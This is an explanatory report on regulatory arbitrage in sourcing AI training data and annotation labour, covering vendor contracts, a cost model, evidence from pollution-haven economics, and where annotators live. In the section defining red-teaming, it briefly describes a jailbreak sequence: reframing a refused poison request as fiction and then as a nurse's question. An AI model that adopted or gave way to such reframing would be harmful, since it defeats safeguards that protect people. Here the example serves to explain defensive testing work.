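# Regulatory arbitrage in sourcing AI training data and human feedback labour

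## What does regulatory arbitrage mean for AI data and feedback?

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of placing an activity in one jurisdiction because its rules cost less to satisfy than the rules elsewhere. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and adds that the people who use it now agree on little about its scope. In artificial intelligence (AI), the practice concerns the people developers need to supply recordings, pictures and text, to judge a model's answers, and to try to make the model misbehave. Many of them live in poorer countries, far from the companies that use their work, and the laws that protect them differ from place to place.

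Battery recycling is an example from outside AI. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air by a factor of ten, while Mexico did not change its limit. US exports of used lead-acid batteries to Mexico had stayed roughly level from 2005 to 2008, but rose fourfold between January 2009 and December 2014. *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarises the study by the economists Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen. The study also found that low birthweight became more common within two miles of the Mexican plants than in areas two to four miles away. Mexican wages were below American wages both before and after 2009, so cheap labour alone does not easily explain why the trade grew when it did.

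### Cheap labour and lawbreaking

Labour-cost arbitrage means placing work where wages are lower, regardless of how the rules differ. A company that sends labelling to Nairobi because a day's work costs less there is doing this, and would be even if Kenya and California had the same laws.

Low wages and weak rules often occur in the same places, and writers tend to treat them together. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German government's development agency, GIZ, lists lower labour costs, widespread informal work and "favourable regulatory environments" as joint reasons why technology firms outsource. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how much each reason matters to the firms. Historical ties can also play a part. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), by Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, outsourcing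 firms often choose locations for their labour costs and their historical ties with the client's country, as French companies do with Madagascar. Separating these motives requires some estimate of what each rule costs an employer.

Regulatory arbitrage is also different from breaking the law. Lawyers distinguish avoidance, where a company lawfully arranges its affairs so that a rule does not apply, from evasion, where the rule applies and the company ignores it. The line can be hard to find, and Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, cites "avoision", which the legal scholar Leo Katz coined for conduct that might be either. The difference is clear at the extremes. A firm that pays the lawful Kenyan wage in Kenya avoids a higher American minimum, while a firm that withholds wages its staff have already earned breaks the law in both countries.

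Pollman describes two forms of regulatory arbitrage. A company can move an activity to another jurisdiction, or it can move the activity into another legal category without crossing a border. Facebook did the first shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect. It changed its terms so that its American headquarters, under less strict privacy law, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users whom its Irish office had previously served. Uber did the second by organising its business so that drivers would count as non-employees. The debate about AI data work is mostly about the choice of jurisdiction, but legal categories also matter because workers classed as independent contractors can miss out on protections that the same country grants to employees.

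### What people do, and what the developer gets

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) defines data work as the labour of collecting, curating, classifying, labelling and verifying data. A data worker is anyone paid to do this work. The human inputs that matter here are data about people, preference labels and red-teaming, which involve quite different tasks.

Data about people can be as simple as a photograph. Miceli and Posada, who studied data workers in Venezuela and Argentina between 2019 and 2021, quote a task that paid $2.50 for a picture of the worker's glasses prescription. Workers on similar tasks might read sentences aloud into a phone, upload pictures of a room, or wear a camera while washing the dishes. Such first-person video, known as egocentric data, is used mainly to train robots. The developer gets the files, usually with the right to use them. Developers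 also gather data about people without hiring anyone, by copying posts, pictures and writing from the internet, and the people concerned may never find out.

A preference label records which of two or more model answers a person judged best. The annotator (a data worker who labels or rates) reads a user's request and the competing answers, checks the answers against written guidelines, marks the best one, and may add a reason. The developer receives a table of requests, answers and choices. This comparison format is older than the current chatbots. In one task that Miceli and Posada collected, workers saw two lists of up to eight search suggestions and chose the better list.

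Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output so that the developer can fix the fault. For example, a red-teamer might ask how to make a poison, be refused, rephrase the request as a scene in a novel, then as a question from a worried nurse, and record which version worked. The developer uses the prompts that got past the model's safeguards for further training and for testing later models. Labelling harmful content is a separate job in which workers sort existing violent or abusive material, though both jobs can involve hours of disturbing reading.

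Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to change a model. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word from a vast amount of text and has then been trained to follow instructions. This model writes several answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would favour. The reward model then scores new answers from the original model, and training adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what five companies have published about their models, Chalkidis (2025) notes that developers increasingly also use AI feedback, in which a model applying written principles produces the preference labels in place of a person.

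### One labelling job, from client to worker

Suppose an AI developer in San Francisco, the client company, wants people to compare several thousand pairs of chatbot answers. It can hire a vendor, which is an outsourcing firm or online platform that finds and pays the workers. One such vendor is the American company Scale AI.

The developer and the vendor sign the first contract. The *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) sets out Scale AI's standard terms, which apply unless the client has signed a separate agreement. California law governs the agreement, and most disputes go to arbitration in San Francisco. The client owns the finished labels. It accepts that Scale AI or its contractors may process the client's material in other countries. It also accepts that some of the labour may come from a "Remote Worker", defined as a remote independent contractor doing subcontracted labelling. The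 client needs Scale AI's written consent to submit personal information or violent, sexual or hateful material. Workers are not parties to the agreement, and its terms bar third parties from enforcing it.

The client normally decides what counts as a correct label. Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents and concluded that clients used them to impose ways of interpreting data that they had already chosen. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), an earlier study of two annotation companies, found much the same. In every project the researchers observed, annotators worked to the client's requirements, and quality checks made their answers conform. Important clients often also hired outside consultants to evaluate the companies' work. Both studies describe work from before the rise of chatbots, much of it on images, so they are stronger evidence about the division of power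 than about how people rate conversational answers today.

The worker signs a different contract, often with a company whose name they may not connect with the vendor. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* covers the websites Outlier and Remotasks, where workers sign up for tasks, and names an affiliate, Smart Ecosystem, Inc. Smart Ecosystem advertised for people to answer questions about sound engineering and check the accuracy of AI-generated text. The job paid up to $31 an hour and could be done remotely from anywhere in the world, with a preference for the United States. The contract was with Smart Ecosystem itself. This arrangement can leave workers unsure whom they work for. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite an investigation which found that Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it.

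Contracts from other vendors give an idea of what a worker at home agrees to. The platform company Toloka (2026), whose registered office is in Amsterdam, makes the client's guidelines for each task part of the worker's contract. It pays for a task once Toloka or the client has accepted the result, and either may reject work that falls short of the guidelines and is unusable. The worker therefore has a direct financial reason to label as the client wishes. Because the worker is an independent contractor, Toloka provides no overtime pay, paid leave or health insurance. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* also makes workers contractors, employed by neither the platform nor the client. Appen (2022), another vendor, assures its clients that its contributors are not the clients' employees.

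The outsourcing company TELUS Digital posts its *Contributor Services Agreement* on the website of a motion-recording project. Under the agreement, the law of the US state of Delaware applies exclusively. On paper, a contributor who films movements at home in Manila therefore has a contract governed by Delaware law. The contributor must still register, pay taxes and obey the law wherever they live. TELUS Digital's customers may enforce the terms against the contributor directly, although the contributor has no contract with them.

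A clause of this kind does not necessarily exclude the employment law of the worker's own country, because a court there may decide that the "contractor" is really an employee. TELUS Digital requires contributors, as far as local law permits, to compensate it for its losses if a court or tax authority makes such a finding. Few contributors could cover those losses, but the requirement shows that the company regards the contractor label as open to challenge.

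### Offices and platforms

Workers at business process outsourcing companies (BPOs) work in the company's offices and answer to human managers. On platforms, software allocates small tasks to people at home and measures their results. Miceli and Posada found that BPOs charge considerably more per item than platforms, and that many machine-learning companies pay the difference because they expect better data from specialised staff they can talk to. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes platforms as the more common way into data work, with most workers acting as independent "work providers" and fewer working for companies, call centres or startups.

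When a company opens an office abroad, workers there have a local employer, usually one bound by that country's employment law. The best-known case is Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya. Pidoux and colleagues cite a *Time* investigation that found Sama's Kenyan employees earned less than two dollars an hour for sorting disturbing text to train ChatGPT. Local employment law did not prevent those wages, but it can give workers access to the courts. Du and Okolo report that a Kenyan court allowed content moderators to sue over mass layoffs.

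The two kinds of vendor also choose their locations differently. An outsourcing firm commits to a country when it rents an office and hires staff there. A platform can admit workers from almost anywhere and then decide which tasks to open to whom. Location still matters to platforms. Toloka, for example, forbids workers from disguising their location or evading its geographic restrictions. Arbitrage by a platform would show in which countries it recruits from and what it pays there, and it could change either without closing an office. Some companies do both kinds of business, so you can't tell from a vendor's name alone how it engages its workers.

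*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of AI's environmental and social effects, argues that outsourcing lets AI producers benefit from workers' labour while escaping the duty to manage them and set their wages. The evidence on instructions complicates this a little, because clients leave pay and working conditions to the vendor but keep close control over the labels themselves.

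### No country is simply "low-protection"

Several kinds of law protect the people whose work or data is used to train AI. Labour law covers pay, hours, safety and dismissal. Privacy law limits what a company may do with a person's face, voice or home. Copyright law determines whether a developer may copy someone's writing or pictures for training without permission. All of these laws depend on enforcement, and they offer little protection where inspectors never visit and a lawsuit costs more than a year's wages. Du and Okolo urge governments to enforce existing labour laws as well as write new ones for data work, which suggests that in some countries the written law overstates how well workers are protected.

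The Facebook case shows that a single ranking of countries would be misleading. The company moved its users' data to the United States, a rich country with high wages, because American privacy law was looser. It had earlier placed the same data in Ireland, which was attractive for its low corporate taxes but later unattractive for its privacy law. A low-protection jurisdiction is therefore a place where the law, or its enforcement, gives the people concerned weaker rights on the matter in question. Which rights matter also depends on the input. Someone who films their kitchen has most to gain from privacy law, an annotator who compares answers all day depends more on labour law, and a novelist whose books a developer has copied depends on copyright.

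The evidence on this market bears on two questions. The first is whether weak protection itself attracts the work, beyond the effects of low wages, a shared language and a supply of willing people. We can't tell from where data workers live, because these conditions tend to occur in the same places. Cases where a law changed but wages did not, as with the lead limit in 2009, are more informative.

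The other question is whether the workers' location shapes the values that models learn. If annotators in Kenya and California prefer different answers, a reward model could learn that difference and pass it on. Detailed instructions and the threat of rejected work reduce this effect by steering annotators towards the client's view of a good answer. Chalkidis found that the companies' documents contain little on how developers choose and train annotators, or on how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. The answer need not follow from the first question, since work that moved purely for low wages could still alter a model's values, and work that moved to escape a law might not.

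## How can arbitrage be told apart from cheap labour?

Regulation is one cost among several, and a company deciding where to send labelling work will add them all up. In a simple model, an hour of work that the client can use costs

w/q + m + k + pL

The hourly wage is w, and q is the share of work that the client accepts. Dividing w by q gives the wage cost of a usable hour, so if the client rejects a fifth of the work, a usable hour costs 1.25 hours' pay. Management (m) covers recruiters, supervisors and quality checks. Compliance (k) is the everyday cost of obeying the law, such as social insurance, safety measures and privacy paperwork. The last term, expected legal liability, is the probability p that a court or regulator makes the company pay for a breach or an injury, multiplied by L, the amount it would pay per usable hour.

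### A worked example

The figures below are invented and in US dollars. Country A is rich, while B and C are poor.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage (w) | 20.00 | 2.50 | 2.30 |
| Share of work accepted (q) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wage per usable hour (w/q) | 21.05 | 3.13 | 2.88 |
| Management (m) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compliance (k) | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Expected liability (pL) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
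| **Total** | **26.05** | **5.53** | **5.48** |

A usable hour costs about $20.50 less in B than in A. Lower wages save about $17.90, and lower compliance and liability costs save $3.60, or 18 percent of the gap, but higher management costs in B offset $1 of the total saving. If A abolished its protections, an hour there would still cost about $22, four times the price in B. If B adopted protections as expensive as A's, its price would rise to about $9, still well below the price in A.

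The choice between B and C is much closer, with C five cents cheaper. Suppose a court in C rules that workers may sue the foreign companies they ultimately work for, raising the chance of a payout worth $10 per usable hour from 1 percent to 10 percent. Expected liability in C rises from $0.10 to $1.00, and the total cost from $5.48 to $6.38. A client that looks only at cost would then move the work to B, although wages have not changed. Legal differences therefore determine which of the two poor countries gets the work, though they explain little about why it left A.

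The model leaves out the cost of moving. A vendor with 500 full-time staff in C, each working 2,000 hours a year, delivers 800,000 usable hours and would save about $680,000 a year by switching to B. That saving might not justify breaking a lease and training new people. A platform with workers already signed up in both countries could switch at little expense.

The balance also depends on whether the developer is sourcing data or labour. A developer that trains a model on its users' posts pays those users no wage, so compliance and liability make up a much larger part of the cost. Privacy and copyright law could therefore have far more influence on whose data a developer takes than labour law has on where it buys labels.

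### Minimum wages are also regulation

The table counts wages and protection separately, but a minimum wage is both. Suppose A has a legal minimum of $20 and annotators there would otherwise accept $16. The law then adds another $4.21 to the cost of each usable hour, and protection's share of the gap between A and B rises from 18 to 38 percent. If employers in A would have to pay $20 anyway to find anyone, the minimum adds nothing. The wage gap alone therefore doesn't show how much the law contributes to it.

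Firms respond to legal minimums. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) found that a higher minimum wage in Indonesia reduced employment among unskilled workers. But not every minimum affects what data workers earn. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) put average pay at Sama's Nairobi centre at $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times the formal Kenyan minimum wage.

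Employment status further complicates the wage term. An employer generally pays for an hour's work whether or not the client likes the result, but a platform such as Toloka pays only for accepted work. In country B, rejected work adds about $0.63 to the employer's cost of a usable hour. A platform that pays the same rate, but only for accepted work, leaves that loss with the worker and saves more than B's compliance and liability costs combined. This saving looks like cheap labour, but part of it comes from the workers' legal status.

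### What would count as evidence?

The effects of wages and law are hard to separate at a single point in time, so the useful evidence is behaviour that low wages alone would not produce.

The clearest evidence of arbitrage would be work that moves after a legal change. If a court in one country increases the liability of client companies, those engaged in arbitrage would move work to countries where liability is still low, even if wages had not changed. Companies seeking cheap labour would instead move work after a pay rise or a change in the exchange rate. Timing alone is not conclusive, because a court case often coincides with strikes and bad publicity, and a client may leave to avoid those. It would help to compare a vendor's business in the affected country with its business elsewhere, and to know when its contracts were due to end.

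Arbitrage can also appear without any movement, when a company treats people differently according to the law that covers them but pays them the same. Meta's regional opt-outs from AI training are a possible example, since Meta pays none of these users. This difference alone shows only that the company gives people what their local law requires. It becomes evidence of arbitrage if the company takes more data from the people with fewer rights.

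Lobbying against liability for subcontractors' conduct is another sign of arbitrage, since a company that chose a country purely for its wages would have little reason to spend money on it. But lobbying can be cheap, and any company would like a smaller legal bill, so such a campaign shows that the rule matters to the company without showing that the company chose the country because of it.

Contracts are even weaker evidence. A company that wants to avoid a particular country's courts might choose foreign law, require arbitration or put another firm between itself and the workers. TELUS Digital applies Delaware law to contributors worldwide, which could be a way to avoid local courts or just to use one contract for everyone. Convenience would be a less likely explanation if a company's terms became stricter only in countries where workers had begun to win cases.

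### What economists found about polluting industries

Economists have studied the same problem with factories for decades. The pollution haven hypothesis is that freer trade concentrates dirty industry in countries with lax environmental law. In their research review *Globalization and the Environment*, Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021) distinguish this from the more modest pollution haven effect, in which stricter rules push some production abroad, even though other factors may matter more to the overall pattern of trade. The imaginary ruling in country C has this more modest kind of effect. For the full hypothesis to hold, weak law, or something that goes along with it, would have to draw the work to poor countries in the first place. They found good recent evidence for the effect and little for the hypothesis.

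Early studies mostly found no sign that strict pollution rules drove industry abroad. Many compared industries at one point in time, and a few even found that industries with high pollution-control costs were leading exporters. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, showed how such comparisons could mislead. Researchers usually measured the strictness of regulation by an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of the value it added. When the dirtiest producers in a sector lose out to foreign competitors, those left at home are cleaner and spend less on average. Imports rise while the measured cost of regulation falls, so regulation seems to do no harm to domestic industry. Studies of data work could make the same mistake. If vendors stop labelling violent material in a country because the legal risk is too high, average compliance costs for the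 remaining work may be low even though the country's rules drove work away.

Levinson and Taylor followed 132 US manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986 and compared each sector with itself over time. They also used the distribution of dirty industries across US states to isolate cost changes that trade had not caused. A 1 percent rise in pollution-control costs increased net imports by 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. For the average industry, the change in net imports due to regulation equalled about 10 percent of the growth in trade. The larger figure for Canada counts against the expectation that work moves mainly to poor countries.

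In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003) studied 382 US industries between 1978 and 1992 and found a difference between rich and poor trading partners. Across all trade, a 10 percent rise in environmental costs went with an increase in net imports of about 0.4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. For trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the increase was about 2 percent. But when the researchers sorted countries by the strictness of their environmental rules instead, the estimate for the lax group was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. Poor countries tend to have both lax rules and low wages, so the study could not fully separate the effect of lax rules from that of low wages.

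Its results on mobility may matter more for AI. Ederington and colleagues measured how easily each industry could relocate, using its transport costs, its spending on buildings and how much it clustered geographically. A 10 percent rise in environmental costs was associated with about 3.2 percent more net imports among the most mobile industries, compared with 0.4 percent among the least mobile. The most polluting industries also tended to be hard to move, which helps explain why earlier researchers had missed the effect. Data labelling needs no heavy industrial plant, and the finished product travels over the internet at almost no cost. If the same pattern holds for data work, it should respond to regulation more than most manufacturing does.

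Findings from other studies vary. Copeland and colleagues cite work by Cherniwchan and Najjar, who found that stricter Canadian air standards cut the export revenue of the average continuing exporter by about 20 percent. Several studies of Europe's carbon market found little or no effect on trade, but they mostly covered years when permits were cheap. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used data on US multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the Clean Air Act Amendments pushed the firms they covered to expand abroad. Those firms' output outside the United States rose by 9 percent because of the law, and the assets they held there rose by 5.3 percent. Even the most tightly regulated firms did not favour developing countries.

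The battery-recycling case is one of the few well-documented moves from a rich country to a poorer one. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, offer it as a counterexample to the World Bank's view that tighter standards have not driven polluters to developing countries. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 62 percent from 2003 to 2008 and by 243 percent over the next five years, while similar Mexican industries grew by 78 percent in the first period and shrank slightly in the second. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $9.6 million a year for 14 plants to meet the new American limit, or roughly $690,000 each. The case is unusual because US law and treaties left Mexico and Canada as the only lawful destinations for the batteries, whereas a company that wants to move labelling has many more countries to choose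 from.

Despite such cases, dirty industry has not migrated generally. Copeland and colleagues describe a study by Levinson covering 1987 to 2001. Over that period, US manufacturing grew by 24 percent while its air pollution fell by about 25 percent. A shift towards cleaner industries accounted for only 13 of the 49 percentage points between those figures, and imports for about 4. Most of the improvement came from cleaner production within each industry. But figures for whole industries can fail to show that a firm has moved only the dirtiest step of its production abroad. Labelling is a single step in making an AI model, so statistics on the whole technology industry could also fail to show that it has moved.

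There is less evidence on labour law. Olney (2013), in *Employment protection and foreign direct investment*, found that countries attracted more foreign investment when they weakened employment protection. The effect was larger for more mobile types of investment, much as Ederington and colleagues found for pollution. Olney also found signs that countries undercut one another's labour standards. Research on union rights is more mixed, and some studies link stronger rights to more investment in developing countries. Investors may value a stable workforce, or countries with stronger rights may attract them for other reasons that the studies don't measure.

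### Evasion of responsibility, or a better job?

The same outsourced job can look like an escape from responsibility or like the best work available locally. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), written by the Aapti Institute, takes the first view. It argues that AI companies deliberately exploit wage differences and place layers of subcontractors between themselves and the workers so that no court can easily hold them responsible. It compares AI with the garment industry, where the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013 led to a binding safety agreement, and notes that AI supply chains have no equivalent. In the cost model, this kind of subcontracting lowers p for the client even if the worker's own country has strong laws, and a company can also avoid responsibility this way with a subcontractor in its own city. Aapti drew on interviews, regional consultations and existing literature,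 which are good sources on what workers go through but reveal less about why a client picked one country over another.

Aguilar's opinion essay *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts more weight on employment status. Aguilar writes that Kenyan workers on Remotasks earn $1.50 to $2 an hour, while Americans may earn $15 or more for identical work, and that classing the Kenyans as contractors lets companies avoid minimum wages. Contractor status removes real protections, but it can't account for most of that gap, because a Kenyan who became an employee would gain the Kenyan minimum wage, not the American one. Sama's workers were employees, and their $301 a month, spread over about 22 nine-hour shifts, also comes to roughly $1.50 an hour.

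That $1.50 is a tenth of American pay but well above the Kenyan minimum. Atkin and colleagues tested whether such a job made people better off. Working with Sama, they randomly divided 1,115 young applicants from Nairobi into three groups. One received ten days of digital training, another received the training and a referral for a job at Sama, and a control group received neither. About two and a half years later, people with the referral were earning 37 percent more than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Only about half of them had ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably larger. Training alone brought no lasting improvement.

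Much of the gain in earnings came from working more hours. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that the control group averaged 27.7 hours a week and that people with a referral worked about a fifth more. Dividing the rise in earnings by the rise in hours suggests that they earned only about 12 percent more per hour. Steady hours are still a benefit where 30 percent of the control group had no job. Women gained more than men, earning 60 percent more than women in the control group, compared with 26 percent for men.

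The trial began in 2017, and the work included tagging images and classifying data for clients such as Google and Walmart. It can't show whether reading descriptions of abuse for the same pay would leave people better off. Formal jobs elsewhere don't reliably beat the alternatives either. In *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health*, Blattman and Dercon randomly offered applicants jobs at five Ethiopian firms. Most of those who took the jobs soon quit. After a year, the offer had not raised employment or income, and health problems had become more common. A $300 grant with business training raised earnings by a third. *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2022) found that the groups had almost completely converged by the five-year follow-up, and that the harm to health also appeared to have been temporary.

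A job can be better than the local alternatives even if the client placed it there to avoid liability. Atkin and colleagues compared Sama's workers with other young people in Nairobi, whereas critics of outsourcing compare them with Americans or with what the client could afford to pay. The practical disagreement is about whether workers would lose their jobs if they were better protected. In *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) compared wage growth before and after the 1990s campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia, and found that the campaigns brought large real wage increases at the firms they targeted. Investment and profits fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close. In their earlier paper, they had found that surviving plants hired enough people to offset the jobs lost in closures.

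Governments have reason to worry about losing the work. In allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0*, Kenya's government describes outsourcing as an important source of jobs for young people and counts 19,650 jobs created in the sector, nearly twice its target. If only one country strengthens its law, it risks losing work, as C did in the example when an extra $0.90 an hour in liability sent the work to B. If B and C both added $0.90, C would still be five cents cheaper than B, and both would cost about a quarter as much as A. Clients would have no reason to move the work, though they might buy fewer hours or replace annotators with AI feedback.

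## Where do the people who label data and rate answers live?

Telling arbitrage from cheap labour requires knowing where data workers live, but there is no worldwide count of them by country. Vendors know where their own workers live, but *Discipline and Label* (2024) notes that such statistics are often proprietary. Academic papers don't supply the missing data either. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 1,603 papers on language technology that involved human annotation, covering 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers gave some account of how annotators were recruited for 90 percent of the tasks, but mentioned their language skills for only 24 percent. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also checked 72 tasks by hand, and so few reported the annotators' country of origin that they could not reliably measure agreement on this item.

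The evidence therefore comes from maps of companies, surveys of workers and the few datasets whose makers published a breakdown by country.

### The map of Africa

Pidoux and colleagues drew their map of Africa with five members of the African Content Moderators Union, who first gathered information on companies they knew from working in the industry. The team then searched corporate websites for each firm's headquarters, offices, staff numbers and clients. They found 17 firms, ten of which have active operations in Africa, spread over 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Five of the ten have their headquarters in Africa, in Kenya, Mauritius or South Africa. The team had client information for only seven firms, and those clients were mostly North American and European. One of the seven, Realm Digital, lists the South African companies Standard Bank and Vodacom as clients.

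A map of this kind shows the countries where a firm has a presence, but not how many people work in each office, and some offices may do no data work at all. The union members explained that outsourcing firms often describe everything they do as "call centre services", and that someone who labels data all day may have a contract as a customer service representative. The map also omits people who work from home, such as the African workers whom Toloka and Sigma AI use without having local offices.

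The staff numbers that the team collected don't show where data workers live. The team recorded 3,047,956 employees for Africashore, which is more than Walmart employs, and 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria, which looks like a worldwide total for the parent group. Neither figure can be a count of African data workers. The team also surveyed 81 workers, but 62 of the 66 who gave a location were in Kenya, and only 21 of the 81 had labelled data, while the rest were content moderators.

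The map is good evidence that the industry reaches most of Africa, but much weaker evidence about arbitrage, because the 43 countries have very different labour laws and the map doesn't show how much work each gets.

### People who work from home

Surveys can reach the platform workers whom the map leaves out. For *Data Work in Egypt*, researchers posted a questionnaire as a task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, in 2024 and received 639 complete responses. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, and about three-quarters were under 35. Most lived in Cairo or Alexandria, and 60 percent had a science or technical degree. Respondents spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms. The researchers defined data work broadly enough to include liking posts and watching videos for pay.

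A survey that recruits people on two platforms describes only those platforms' users, so it can't show how many Egyptians do this work. The best-known international survey, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) published in 2018 and which covered 3,500 workers from 75 countries, has the same limitation.

The evidence on Latin America is thinner. For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators found through online communities and personal contacts. She reports that most gig workers in the region come from Venezuela, Colombia, Chile and Peru, but 30 people are too few to rank countries. Mushro is also affiliated with the vendor Sapien AI.

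Writers on Asia usually name India and the Philippines as the main centres. *AI Labor in Asia* (Teerakowitkajorn, 2025) cites a Tech Global Institute report for the claim that outsourcing firms in the two countries employ millions of people, in work ranging from content moderation to data annotation. That figure probably covers the whole outsourcing industry, much of which is call centres, so the share who label data could be small.

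In India, some of the work has moved away from the technology hubs. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes Data Futures, a company headquartered in Bangalore that wins contracts there and passes them to six annotation centres in smaller cities and towns.

### China keeps the work at home

Chinese companies have taken this pattern much further. For *Global data empires* (2025), Wu, Muldoon and Xia visited 11 labelling sites in China between July 2019 and January 2024 and interviewed 192 people, more than half of them annotators and their supervisors. They relied on existing research for their comparison with American firms, so their evidence on the United States is less direct.

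American companies often send labelling abroad, through outsourcing firms and platforms, and the US government leaves the choice to them. Chinese companies seldom do. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and others send the work from the east coast to poorer inland provinces such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Gansu, a practice that Wu and colleagues call "inland-sourcing". Much of it goes to data labelling bases, which typically have 50 to 100 workers and serve a single technology company. One base in Guizhou is in a community the government built to resettle poor villagers. The local government waived the rent for three years and asked the company to give priority to women with little education, middle-aged women and divorcees. Larger "factories" of 500 to 1,000 people work for several clients. In Chongqing, the local government gave one of them four floors of a skyscraper for free.

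Low pay is part of the bases' appeal to companies. Workers there earn a basic 1,500 yuan (about $209) a month, plus bonuses for each piece of work. But a base usually costs the company more than an outside contractor would, even with subsidies. Managers and engineers told Wu and colleagues that companies accept the extra cost to keep their data secret, since the data a company labels can reveal what it plans to build next.

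The law also keeps the work in China. The country strictly controls the export of data, and people at major AI companies spoke of "double walls" that stop foreign data from coming in and Chinese data from going out. Language is another possible explanation, because there are few large, poor, Chinese-speaking countries to send the work to. Wu and colleagues think it matters less than security and politics, since image labelling also stays in China even though it often requires no Chinese.

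China therefore shows that a company can find cheap labour without crossing a border. Law also affects where the work is done there, but through a strict rule on data exports rather than weak protection for workers.

There may be regulatory arbitrage within China as well. Small brokers take work from the big companies and pass it down to ever cheaper towns. According to Wu and colleagues, this pressures those towns to offer more subsidies, cut labour costs and relax labour regulations. They don't give examples of rules that towns relaxed, so it is hard to know how much looser regulation matters compared with free rent.

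China also publishes one of the few official counts of data workers. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that about 140,000 people do data annotation in seven pilot cities. The national total must be higher. The seven include the large provincial capitals Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha, so not all of the work goes to small inland towns. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) says that there will soon be 39 pilot cities, and China's planning agency, the NDRC, wants the industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year until 2027.

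Foreign vendors have also set up in China. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) gives the example of Sapien AI, which is based in San Francisco and has many of its labellers in China. When Feng and Cao (2025) visited its new office in north-east China for the US broadcaster NPR, the founder mentioned growing business in China since the success of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Sapien may have chosen the location partly to be near its customers.

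### Disproportionate compared with what?

The claim that AI developers rely "disproportionately" on poorer countries needs a baseline. The broadest figures are in the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), which puts the number of online gig workers between 154 million and 435 million. The lower estimate, which leaves out China, comes from website traffic and data that researchers copied from platforms, and the higher one comes from an online survey in 17 countries. Casilli (2023) points out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that online gig work includes freelancing as well as small tasks, so a web designer counts as much as an annotator. Online labour indices have a different bias. The best known began with five English-language platforms and has since added a few Spanish and Russian ones, but the World Bank says it still covers few regional platforms.

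These figures can't show how many data workers a country has, and whether a region's share looks large or small depends on the comparison. Fast Company reports the World Bank's finding that low- and middle-income countries account for 40 percent of traffic to gig platforms. Those countries have about five-sixths of the world's people and roughly three-quarters of its internet users, so they do less online gig work than either share would suggest. But 40 percent is large compared with their share of demand for the work, because most demand comes from rich countries. Latin America and the Caribbean have about 46 million of the 435 million workers in the World Bank survey, or 11 percent, compared with about 8 percent of the world's population.

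At least one preference dataset has a detailed breakdown of where its annotators live. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which the chip company NVIDIA commissioned and released publicly. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of model answers. Scale AI found the annotators for general, science and coding questions, and another vendor, Translated, found those for other languages. The table shows the percentage of annotators from selected countries.

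| | General | Science | Coding | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Australia | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| India | 2.8 | 2.5 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| Mexico | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Bangladesh | none | none | 3.2 | none |
| Kenya | none | none | none | 0.6 |

Canada has about 0.5 percent of the world's population but supplied nearly 11 percent of the general annotators. India has about 18 percent of the population and supplied less than 3 percent. Comparing against each country's share of English speakers or university graduates instead narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it, because India has more of both than Canada. For coding, India's share of annotators is close to its share of the world's population.

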